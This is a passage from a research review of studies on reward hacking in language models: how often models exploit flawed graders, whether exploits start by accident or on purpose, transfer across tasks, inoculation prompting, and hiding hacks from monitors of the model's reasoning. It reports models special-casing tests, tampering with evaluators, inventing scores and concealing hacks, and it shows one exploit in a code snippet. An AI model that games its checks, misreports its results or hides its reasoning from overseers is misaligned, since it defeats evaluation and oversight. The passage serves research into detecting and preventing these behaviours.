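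No such control exists for the commercial and open models that companies have trained for reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models from before and after such training, on eight tasks with opportunities to exploit the scoring. In the four pairs, the exploit rate rose by between 32% and 170% of its starting value.

The OLMo 3 pair had the smallest increase. Its earlier version had already learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up some of their behavior. The next smallest increase was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to R1.

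Averaged across models, the exploit rate rose by 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others. All the models had trained on math and code, so they may already have been rewarded for some of the coding exploits, such as special-casing an incorrect test, in which case those exploits were not held out.

The other tasks are a better test of transfer. In one, the model works in customer service and can improve its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. In another, it can reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale. Training on math and code would not directly reward either behavior, although some of the models were also trained with reinforcement learning on a broader range of tasks.

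The two percentages are hard to compare without the starting rates, since a rate can quadruple from 10% but can't even double from 60%. The difference between coding and the other tasks therefore doesn't by itself show how quickly transfer weakens with distance.

Greater ability probably accounts for some of the increase too. Some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks, including one that required working through files on a command line, and so never got far enough to exploit the scoring. Asking both models in each pair to exploit the scoring, as EleutherAI did, would help show whether ability explains the difference between them. If both succeeded equally often when asked, a difference in how often they did it unasked would reflect something other than ability. The researchers also cannot tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded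 and how much from the general style of reasoning that training encourages.

Thaman's benchmark includes a comparison of two models with similar general ability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 completed 77.8% of tasks correctly and R1-Zero completed 81.2%. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero used them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

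The models also differed in the exploits they used. V3 mostly read answers from files it was not supposed to use. R1-Zero more often faked intermediate results or tampered with the evaluation. When R1-Zero was asked to train and test a machine-learning model, it once read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores.

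V3's low exploit rate depended at least partly on the difficulty of the tasks. On harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat, its rate rose to 3.9%, so it could carry out more exploits than it used on the standard versions. R1-Zero's rate also rose, to 22.3%.

But the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning increased R1-Zero's tendency to exploit. V3's supervised training might have reduced a tendency that both models had after pretraining, and Thaman did not test their shared starting point. It is also unclear which exploits, if any, earned reward during R1-Zero's training, so the result is consistent with either transfer or direct reward.

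### Transfer across formats

If training has only made a model familiar with a type of prompt, its behavior should change little on a completely different format. *Countdown-Code* is therefore a weak test of transfer, because its prompts are similarly worded. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a larger change in format. They trained a small model to game coding tasks and then tested it for sycophancy, here meaning that it abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

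The sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although training had not rewarded it, and training on sycophancy also increased gaming in code. Familiarity with a format is an unlikely explanation, because changing an answer under pressure looks nothing like manipulating a test. Both behaviors may draw on the same idea of satisfying an evaluator rather than being truthful. But training a model to exploit a reward can also damage its general performance, and that alone might make it give up correct answers more easily.

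Khursheed and colleagues found a case where transfer seemed to be limited by format. During training in the exploitable coding environments, they added conversations that rewarded the model for following its written rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations. Compared with adding ordinary chat, this did not reduce exploits on the impossible coding problems. It did reduce them on the mostly text-based School of Reward Hacks, where the two versions of the model exploited 26% and 24% of tasks, compared with 37% for both after ordinary chat.

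The rule was the same in both settings, so both rates should have fallen if rewarding an idea in one format strengthened it equally in all formats. But the coding environments, unlike the writing tasks, were directly rewarding exploits at the same time, which may have overwhelmed a weaker effect from the conversations.

Of these results, EleutherAI's is the best evidence of transfer between distinct exploits, because its exploit types work in different ways, though they all share one format. The sycophancy result is better evidence of transfer across formats, but it has a more serious alternative explanation.

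### What the same gain would do for a rare exploit

Most of these exploits were already fairly common before training, but the closeness argument is about rare ones. Log-odds allow a rough comparison. Going from 28% to 78% raises the log-odds by 2.2, which multiplies the odds by about nine. The same increase in log-odds would take an exploit from one in a million to about nine in a million.

The table shows this calculation for four of the results. The last column is the chance that an exploit starting at a rate of one in a million would appear at least once in 100,000 rollouts after the same gain. Without any gain, the chance is about 10%.

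| Comparison | Before | After | Odds multiplied by | Chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained without oversight and tested with it | 23% | 50% | 3.3 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, minor to serious harm | 28% | 78% | 9 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS 20B on impossible coding problems, Khursheed and colleagues | 3% | 38% | 20 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, Thaman | 0.6% | 13.9% | 27 | 93% |

The last two rows may include direct reward for the same exploits, so they could overstate transfer. The calculation also assumes that a rare exploit gains as much in log-odds as a common one, which none of these experiments tested. If rare exploits do gain as much, transfer of this size could make an exploit that starts at one in a million likely enough to appear during a long training run. An exploit that starts at one in a billion would have less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in 100,000 rollouts, even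 after the largest gain in the table.

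## Whether models find exploits by thinking of them or by accident

The first premise of the closeness argument is that a model already has the idea of an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. If that idea leads the model to the exploit, some sign of it should appear before or alongside the first exploits, for example in the model's written reasoning. But a model can also find an exploit by accident. With the `run_tests()` loophole, a model might print a few example results out of habit, as programmers often do at the end of a file, and earn full reward without any thought of cheating.

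### Early exploits with no sign of intent

In a later study, EleutherAI looked for early signs of reward hacking on the same kind of coding problems, each with a flawed checker and a hint about the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some exploit types, then measured how often copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints) used other types. They chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning partly because they could run more experiments and the learning curve was more predictable. The exploit rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last.

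At three of the checkpoints, the researchers searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Exploits examined | Share with no exploit-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

EleutherAI concludes that most early exploits looked accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that exploited the checker. Exploits began to look deliberate only later in training. The four exploits at checkpoint 6 are too few to show much, since three out of four is compatible with a true share from about 20% to 99%. The 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 are better evidence. Even when the reasoning there included exploit-related words, the first typically appeared about three quarters of the way through.

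Accidental exploits continued as deliberate ones became more common. If the examined exploits are typical, those without exploit-related words rose from about 0.3% of attempts at checkpoint 15 to 1.1% at checkpoint 44, while those with such words rose from about 0.2% to 5.5%.

The hints contained enough information to carry out each exploit, so "accidental" here does not mean random. One of the flawed checkers passes the expected answer to any function that accepts an argument called `debug_provide_result`. A model that reads about this argument in the problem description might write the following.

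```python
def median(xs, debug_provide_result=None):
    if debug_provide_result is not None:
        return debug_provide_result
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

The model could add the argument because the description seems to require it, and never consider whether returning its value is cheating. Without the hint, it would almost never write this code, so such accidents should be much rarer in environments whose descriptions don't reveal their flaws. The word search could also miss real intent, because a model can plan the same exploit in neutral language, such as "the evaluator supplies the result, so I return it".

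EleutherAI is inconsistent about which problems it used for training. It says several times that the model trained on 674 problems covering 14 exploit types, and that it tracked different exploits. But one sentence says the model trained on the 611 problems in the test set. The reported numbers of steps and passes imply about 600 training problems, which is closer to 611. Separate sets are still likelier, because EleutherAI repeatedly describes the results as generalization and had also tested on held-out exploit types in its earlier fine-tuning study. If the model did train on the test problems, the rising exploit rate would reflect imitation instead of transfer, but the model's reasoning would still have turned to exploits only after the first exploits had appeared.

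### Estimating the probability of deliberate exploits

The study mainly aimed to estimate an exploit's probability while it was still too low to measure by counting. The researchers used importance sampling, in which they changed how the model's reasoning began so that exploits became more common, then corrected for the change.

They first made a donor, a second copy of GPT-OSS 20B that they fine-tuned on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they let the donor reason again, it still exploited the checker in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it intended to. The researchers took the first few words of this reasoning, had the model under study continue from them, and recorded whether the result was an exploit. With m samples, the estimate for one problem is

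p̂ = (1/m) · Σᵢ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the borrowed opening, p(yᵢ) is its probability under the model being studied, and q(yᵢ) is its probability under the donor. Eᵢ is 1 if the completed attempt is an exploit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the donor begins with "The checker has a flaw" in one attempt out of ten, the studied model does so in one out of 100,000, and half of the continuations are exploits. One sample in twenty is then an exploit with this opening, and each counts as 1/10,000 of an exploit. The estimate is 1 in 200,000, which is how often the studied model would exploit by this route.

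Now suppose the studied model also exploits by accident. One attempt in ten opens with "First, read the input format", and one in a thousand of those ends in an exploit. That adds 1 in 10,000 to the true rate, twenty times as much as the deliberate route. But if the donor uses this opening only once in a million attempts, an experiment with a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it. The method is right on average only because it would give an enormous weight to any sample with that opening.

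EleutherAI's estimates failed in this way. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct counting gave about 3 in 10,000. Across the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. By checkpoint 44, the estimate was within a factor of six of the measured rate. After that it was too high, and sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

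EleutherAI explains the underestimates by saying that the borrowed openings contained reasoning about exploits from the start, whereas most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning. The word counts support this explanation, but the underestimates alone would not, because the donor could also have missed deliberate reasoning that the studied model would have phrased differently.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each exploit type, the researchers measured how steeply the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints and used that slope to predict whether the type's rate would ever exceed 10%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen type that exceeded 10% had a steeper slope than a randomly chosen type that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC reached 0.90 within about five training steps and 1.00 within about fourteen.

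This is possible because the estimates track deliberate exploits, which later became the majority. The probability of these exploits was already rising when they were too rare to affect the overall count. For comparison, the researchers tracked the probability the model assigned to the code of example exploits with no reasoning before it, but this predicted no better than chance.

However, the prediction task was easy, because eight of the ten cases that stayed below 10% came from training on unrelated data. The slopes therefore mostly distinguished models that were learning exploits from models that were not. EleutherAI draws no firm conclusion from the other two cases.

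The borrowed openings also provide some of the best evidence for the first premise. At the first checkpoint, when fine-tuning had barely started, five words of the donor's reasoning raised the exploit rate from about 0.03% to 4.1%, and a hundred words raised it to 18.6%. The model could therefore already recognize and carry out many of these exploits, at least with a hint in the prompt, but it seldom began to reason toward them.

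The rate of exploits depended heavily on how the reasoning was worded. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reasoning to lead toward the same exploits, the rate rose to only 0.5% with five words and 0.9% with a hundred. The donor's five-word openings were typically about 400,000 times as probable under the studied model as Claude's. A researcher who tried only Claude's version could have concluded that the exploits were far from anything the model would do.

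Some exploits may depend on deliberate reasoning more than others. Four of the more complicated types did not appear until checkpoint 25. In one of them, the submitted code has to search the variables of the functions that called it for the expected answer, which is hard to do by accident. When these four types did appear, the estimated rate was 0.08% and the measured rate was 0.1%. If nearly all such exploits were deliberate, the two rates should be close. But the estimates were noisy, and EleutherAI notes that those for the other types were converging at about the same time.

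### Using an exploit before understanding it

Fine-tuning shows a model finished exploits, so the model may learn the code before the idea. Reinforcement learning is a better test, because the model has to produce the first exploit itself. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 3,200 programming problems whose tests had three weaknesses. A program could override equality, end the test program early, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. The prompts did not mention these weaknesses.

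At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions. For each one, they asked whether it solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there is a specific way it could pass those tests without solving the task. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked in the model's activations for the three abilities these questions test.

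| Ability or behavior | Onset in answers or behavior | Onset in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution could pass | Step 103 | Step 96 |
| Sustained hacking | Step 164 | |

The first exploits came much earlier than sustained hacking, which means that at least 25% of rollouts hacked in two evaluations in a row. This sequence therefore does not show that the idea developed before the behavior. In one example, the model at step 40 was already using an object that compares equal to everything, about 60 steps before it could reliably explain such exploits. It described the object as a way to ensure equality with the target and believed the solution was correct. By step 80 it was unsure whether this counted. By step 140 it wrote that the object did not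 solve the problem but that the tests would still accept it.

The model's assessment of other hacks changed in the same way. From a fixed set of hacks, it defended 82% as correct solutions at step 40 and 14% at step 200. The share it acknowledged as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%.

So the model seems to have used at least one exploit before understanding that it was one. It may have learned what the tests accept from the reward for those early uses, which may then have made hacking more common. The order of the onsets cannot rule this out, since hacking could have earned reward at a low rate throughout the first 164 steps.

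Understanding did predict later hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5% of rollouts, those with the highest scores on the three questions hacked in an average of 37% of rollouts twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with the lowest scores.

The researchers also tested whether hacking depended on these abilities by finding a direction in the activations for each one and removing all three as the model worked. This cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. However, the model also produced fewer honest but incomplete solutions that happened to pass the flawed tests, and more outright failures. The directions may therefore represent a concern with passing tests in general, not just through exploits. They were also taken from step 200, when hacking was already common,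 so the result is only weak evidence about what produced the first exploits.

Another experiment fits the closeness argument better. At step 180, when about 40% of rollouts hacked, the researchers made three copies of the model and trained each further with two of the three weaknesses fixed. Each copy moved to the exploit that still worked, which made up 85% to 91% of its hacks 60 steps later. The copies became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before they used it more. Here the idea does seem to come before the increase in use, though the model had already learned to hack and may have been using all three exploits at some rate.

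In another copy, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model remained just as able to recognize and explain hacks. When the flawed tests returned after 80 steps, sustained hacking came back in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. This resembles the case in the closeness argument, where a model understands an exploit but seldom uses it. But even a 3% rate gives training many hacks to reward, so the quick return does not show that understanding caused it.

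Model size made a large difference. The 14-billion-parameter version ended with a hacking rate of 65%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached only 8% and did not learn to explain exploits well. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score for explaining exploits of any model in the comparison of sizes and families, but it hacked in only 48% of rollouts, so a model can understand an exploit well and still often not use it.

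### A general idea of taking shortcuts

From the first steps of training, the two small models in *From Rebound to Remedy* tried to rewrite the tests, but at first they may just have been writing tests the way programmers do, with no idea of cheating. Before they switched to print statements, they wrote real assertions that their own solutions could fail, which a model trying to cheat has no reason to do.

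To find out what the models represented while hacking, Wu and Tang compared pairs of sentences unrelated to code. In one pair, someone evaluated on closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They used such pairs to derive a direction for taking shortcuts.

The shortcut direction separated hacking rollouts from the rest with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style scored between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated also tracked hacking much less closely. Reinforcement learning barely altered the shortcut direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the directions before and after training. So both models had a general concept of gaming a measure before training, and their activations moved toward it when they hacked.

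Wu and Tang's results do not show that the concept caused the hacking. The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate, not before it. The direction might also respond to something simpler, such as a test function that contains only print statements. Comparing hacks with honest solutions that define their own working tests would check this better than controlling for wordiness or style.

Wu and Tang also removed the shortcut component from the activations while the models generated their training rollouts. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked 72% of the time, compared with 99.9% without the intervention, and Llama 3.2 3B hacked 53% of the time, compared with 79%. If the models could reach the exploit only through the shortcut concept, removing it should have reduced hacking much more. The models may have learned the exploit without the concept, or they may have represented the same idea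 in other ways that the intervention didn't remove.

### Searching within one context

Some models can find an exploit by looking for it, without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text-based games in which the model can also browse a simulated file system. They planted exploits there so that a program could detect each one. In the word-guessing game Wordle, one file contained the answer, and opening it counted as a hack.

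The researchers had GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play series of ten games, in which the models could see everything from earlier games. The models often played several games before they first hacked by opening the file. After that, they almost always hacked again. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setup.

Only the models' context changed between games, not their parameters, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the jump. To find the exploit the first time, a model has to think of exploring the files, look in the right place and notice that one of them gives the answer. The location then stays in its context, and it can repeat the exploit with a single command. Of the three factors in an exploit's probability, considering it and carrying it out are now nearly certain, so the probability depends mainly on whether the model chooses to use it.

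Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding the file in each game until it succeeds, and then opens it in every later game. Over a series of ten games, it has a 40% chance of hacking at least once, and on average it hacks in 24% of its games. Testing single games would give a rate of 5%. Similarly, a coding agent's rollout can contain dozens of commands, so a low chance of finding an exploit with each command can add up to a high chance per rollout.

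The first hack in a series could still be accidental. A model might open the file as a routine check, before it knows what the file contains, and the detector would count this as a hack. Repeated hacks are harder to explain as accidents. In separate single-game tests, most models also hacked more when the games were harder, and all of them hacked less when the prompt forbade it, which suggests that choice played a part.

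Models can also find rare exploits during training through this kind of search. A successful rollout would contain both the search and the exploit, so the reward would reinforce both. The model could then learn to look through files for answers, which would help in many environments with completely different flaws. It would only need the idea that searching might help, without having a particular exploit in mind beforehand.

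### Exploits with no visible reasoning

A lack of exploit-related words in a model's written reasoning is only weak evidence that an exploit was accidental. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, about a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked were missing from its written reasoning. Training can widen this gap. For example, in a small experimental run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), a penalty for reward hacking applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

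During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about level. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

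Google's figures also suggest that searching a model's reasoning for words like "cheat" overstates how often it hacks without mentioning it. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but if the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about 10%. The model may therefore have kept discussing many of its hacks in milder language, which a word search would miss.

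But concealment probably doesn't explain EleutherAI's result. A penalty on reasoning made hacks more silent as training went on, whereas EleutherAI's model became more open, and the share of its exploits without any exploit-related words fell from 62.5% to 16.7%. It would be strange for a model to hide its intentions when exploits were rare and then discuss them freely when they were common. More plausibly, the early exploits needed little thought. A model can copy a special string from the problem description into a comment without reasoning about it, however much it knows about cheating.

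Larger models may reason more explicitly about exploits from the start. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that another model could detect reward hacking in frontier reasoning models by reading their reasoning, often far more effectively than by looking at actions and outputs alone. OpenAI reports that checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader wanted, without special prompting. Neither result shows that such reasoning came before the first exploit, but both make deliberate discovery more plausible in these models than in a 3-billion-parameter one.

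### What remains of the first premise

Models seem to have the general idea of gaming a measure before reinforcement learning starts, and they can carry out some specific exploits almost immediately once their reasoning begins in the right direction. It is less certain that training finds its first exploits through that idea. In EleutherAI's study, most early exploits had no visible connection to an idea of cheating, and when the Qwen model first wrote objects that always compare equal, it seemed to believe they were correct.

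This gives direct reward a larger role than the closeness argument assumes. If a model can reach an exploit by accident, it can learn the exploit without a shared idea, because the scorer rewards accidental and deliberate exploits equally. The closeness argument matters more for exploits that are too complicated to occur by accident, such as the five exact commands that overwrite a stored score.

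Those exploits might still depend on accidents indirectly. A model could stumble into an easy exploit, earn reward for it, learn why it works, and only then start looking for harder ones. In that case, transfer between exploits would be weak early in training and grow stronger once the model had learned to reason about what passes the tests. Researchers could check this by training two copies of a model in environments that contain the same difficult exploit, with easy exploits that the model can reach by accident in only one of the environments. If understanding grows out of rewarded accidents, the copy trained without the easy exploits should find the difficult one much later, or never.

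## Whether generalization follows the idea or the behavior

Most transfer experiments change the idea and the behavior together. A model trained on examples of exploits practices writing a certain kind of code, and it is also exposed to the idea of passing a check without doing the work. If it later uses other exploits, either could be the reason. The closeness argument depends on the idea being what generalizes, so the most useful experiments vary the idea and the behavior separately.

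### Documents that describe reward hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained Anthropic models on documents that discuss the idea of reward hacking but contain no examples of the behavior. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about fictional worlds, one in which Claude reward hacks whenever it can and one in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length and use the related words about equally often. The first set had 149.9 million tokens and the second 92.3 million, and training made three passes over each. Ordinary pretraining would rarely concentrate so much text on one subject, though most of the change in the models came within the first 59 million tokens.

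The researchers then gave the models everyday tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. In the largest model, documents about a hacking Claude raised the reward hacking rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the hacking documents and fell to 2.9% with the honest ones. Since both sets used the same vocabulary, the models must have responded to what the documents claimed.

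The effect did not appear at every size. In model L, the documents about a hacking Claude produced no increase, and the researchers don't know why. In the small model S, the documents about an honest Claude produced no decrease, perhaps because 10–15% of its answers were already off topic.

A rarer exploit, overwriting the test function, also became more common. After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku tried this in 0.02% of coding problems. When it had also been trained on the documents about a hacking Claude, it tried in 0.09% and succeeded in 0.03%. No other version succeeded. The model did not have to discover the weakness, because the prompt showed the grading code with comments that pointed it out.

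This increase multiplied the odds of overwriting by 4.5, while the odds of the more common hacks in Haiku rose by a factor of only 1.8. This is only weak evidence that rare exploits can gain at least as much in log-odds as common ones, because the two figures come from different prompts and stages of training, and rates this low are based on very few attempts.

More realistic training afterward removed the worst effects. Under every method the researchers tried, test overwriting fell to zero or close to it, and most of the increase in deception disappeared. Some milder effects survived, especially after reinforcement learning. In another experiment, supervised training left models with little visible interest in reward, and the researchers then trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All of the models hacked more, but those previously trained on text about a hacking Claude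 reasoned about maximizing reward far more often than the others, so the idea had evidently survived the supervised training.

### The same code with a different request

Inoculation prompting changes the idea associated with an exploit by explicitly asking for it in the training prompt, so that the same behavior becomes following an instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on Python problems whose solutions all hard-coded the answer to the visible test. In some runs, they added an instruction to write code that works only on that test. They then tested the model on new problems without the instruction.

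The inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same solutions with an ordinary prompt. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the model before training, although their training data contained only hacks. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, helped much less, so a mismatch between training and test prompts doesn't explain the benefit.

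Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for how this could work. Let h₀ be the hacking rate before training without the request, h₁ the rate before training with it, and h\* the rate that training produces on its own prompts. After inoculated training, the rate without the request is

h₀ + k · (h\* − h₁)

where k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the request. Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time normally and 60% when asked, and the training data would push it to 90%. Ordinary training takes it from 5% to 90%. Inoculated training has to supply only the last 30 points, so even if all of that carries over, the model ends at 35%.

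The formula implies that requests that already produce more hacking should protect better. They mostly did, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four experiments. But inoculation also worked on Qwen 2, even though none of the instructions made the untrained model hack. One explanation is that k was small because the model learned to hack only when told to. Another is that the request raised the probability of hacking, but too little to observe. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes inoculation in terms of log-probabilities, and on that scale a rise from one in 100 million to one in 10,000 covers about half the distance to 90%. A few hundred samples would probably show no hacks at either rate.

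The wording of the training prompt determines which part of the behavior spreads. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally makes a model give malicious answers on other subjects. When the training prompt called the model "a malicious, evil assistant", the malicious answers nearly disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code without that prompt. Wichers and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small model to praise users and agree with them. Training prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise but not the agreement. A model can therefore learn a behavior without the broader trait that usually comes with it, which is hard to explain if generalization depends only on the training outputs.

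The method requires the developer to know about the exploit in advance, so it can't address the unsuspected exploits that the closeness argument is about. Small changes in wording can undo it. In the praise experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. The method's effect may also wear off with longer training, and two of the six models tested became more willing to misbehave on request.

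The behavior can also return under prompts that ask for the opposite. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The trained copies almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but many did so at substantial rates when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. Familiar wording may not be the best explanation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in two Qwen2.5 models, prompts tended to bring a behavior back when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that similarity inside the model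 can differ from similarity as a reader would judge it.

### Hacking despite an instruction not to

These inoculation results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed. In reinforcement learning, a request to hack also makes hacks more common in the rollouts, so training rewards more of them.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B and the loophole that lets a model define its own `run_tests()` function. Ordinary training used a system prompt that described the model as a programmer, and inoculated training used one that encouraged hacking. The table gives the percentage of test answers that contained the hack. Before training, this percentage was zero under every prompt.

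| System prompt during testing | Ordinary training | Inoculated training | Training with a persona penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 49.8 | 42.7 | 0.2 |
| None | 41.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Instruction not to hack | 53.6 | 39.1 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, the model hacked as often when the prompt forbade it as when it did not. Inoculation helped only somewhat, and its results varied widely between runs. It also eliminated most of the improvement in honest accuracy.

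Zhao and colleagues propose that the spread occurs because a model's default persona, the character it shows when no prompt assigns one, influences its behavior under every other prompt. If so, training that changes the default should spread widely, and training under a prompt that elicits a very different character should stay local. To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models across two base models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Behavior learned under more distant prompts spread less, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

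They also changed the distance directly by first training a model to answer ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. When the model later learned to hack under the playful prompt, the hacking spread completely to other prompts. Without the earlier training, hacking was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than elsewhere. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation, although the earlier training may have changed more than the persona.

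The last column of the table shows results from training with a penalty on changes to how the model behaves when it has no system prompt. Hacking almost vanished under the programmer prompt too, where the penalty did not apply, and accuracy under that prompt rose nearly as much as in ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept hacks so unlikely in general that training had few chances to sample and reward one. If so, an exploit's probability carries over between contexts strongly enough to keep it out of the rollouts as well as to introduce it.

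However, every cell in the table concerns the same exploit. The experiment shows that the habit of using that exploit does not depend on instructions, but it does not show that the habit generalizes to other exploits through a concept.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes closer to separating the habit of hacking from what hacking means to the model. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at the available exploits. In some runs, a system prompt called reward hacking acceptable. In others, the model had first been trained on about 56,000 documents arguing much the same. In both cases, the model learned to hack almost every time. Models given the system prompt showed no more misconduct in other settings, such as blackmail or framing a colleague, than models that never learned to hack. Models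 trained on the documents showed more misconduct than models given neither the system prompt nor the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

The documents also made the exploits easier to learn. With the documents, nearly every run was hacking within 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs without them. The closeness argument would predict this for a model that already has the idea. But the documents contained both facts about the exploits and approval of them, and either could have made them easier to learn.

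### Raising hacking with hack-free answers

If the idea of an exploit can spread without the behavior, training might increase reward hacking even when every answer it reinforces is honest. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) produced this result with GPT-4o-mini in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. In their coding problems, one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing that test.

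They first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They then drew ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, and filtered again, which left 146 examples. They removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased significantly more often than before. Training on honest answers with the instruction left in place made it special-case less.

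The answers were honest, but half of the reasoning passages before them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect expectations, then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce such reasoning without being asked.

Of the three factors in an exploit's probability, this training would raise how often the model considers special-casing and lower how often it chooses it once considered. Suppose a model considers special-casing on 10% of problems and chooses it half of those times, for a rate of 5%. If training changes these figures to 60% and 30%, the rate rises to 18%. If the model instead starts at 80% and 50% and training changes these to 90% and 30%, the rate falls from 40% to 27%. Consistent with this, the same examples increased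 hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often before training. Every model hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction left in.

One reader of the post questioned whether the data was free of hacks, since a language model had judged the answers. Azarbal replied that she had read many of the examples herself, searched the reasoning for words such as "test" and "incorrect", and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. Those solutions made up to 2% of the data. In the number-puzzle experiments, a smaller share of hacks had an effect, but only once reinforcement learning rewarded the cheating. No reinforcement learning followed here, so a few remaining hacks would be unlikely to cause a visible rise in hacking. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed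 no judge because the model picked one of two programs.

Hidden information in the honest answers is harder to rule out. Models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained to cheat at games wrote only sequences of numbers, and models fine-tuned on those numbers hacked in 58.3% of episodes, compared with at most 10.9% for the controls. Azarbal and colleagues argue that subliminal learning cannot fully explain their result, because the examples also affected other OpenAI models, and subliminal effects should be weak between different models. Training on the code without the reasoning would test this, but they had not done so when they published.

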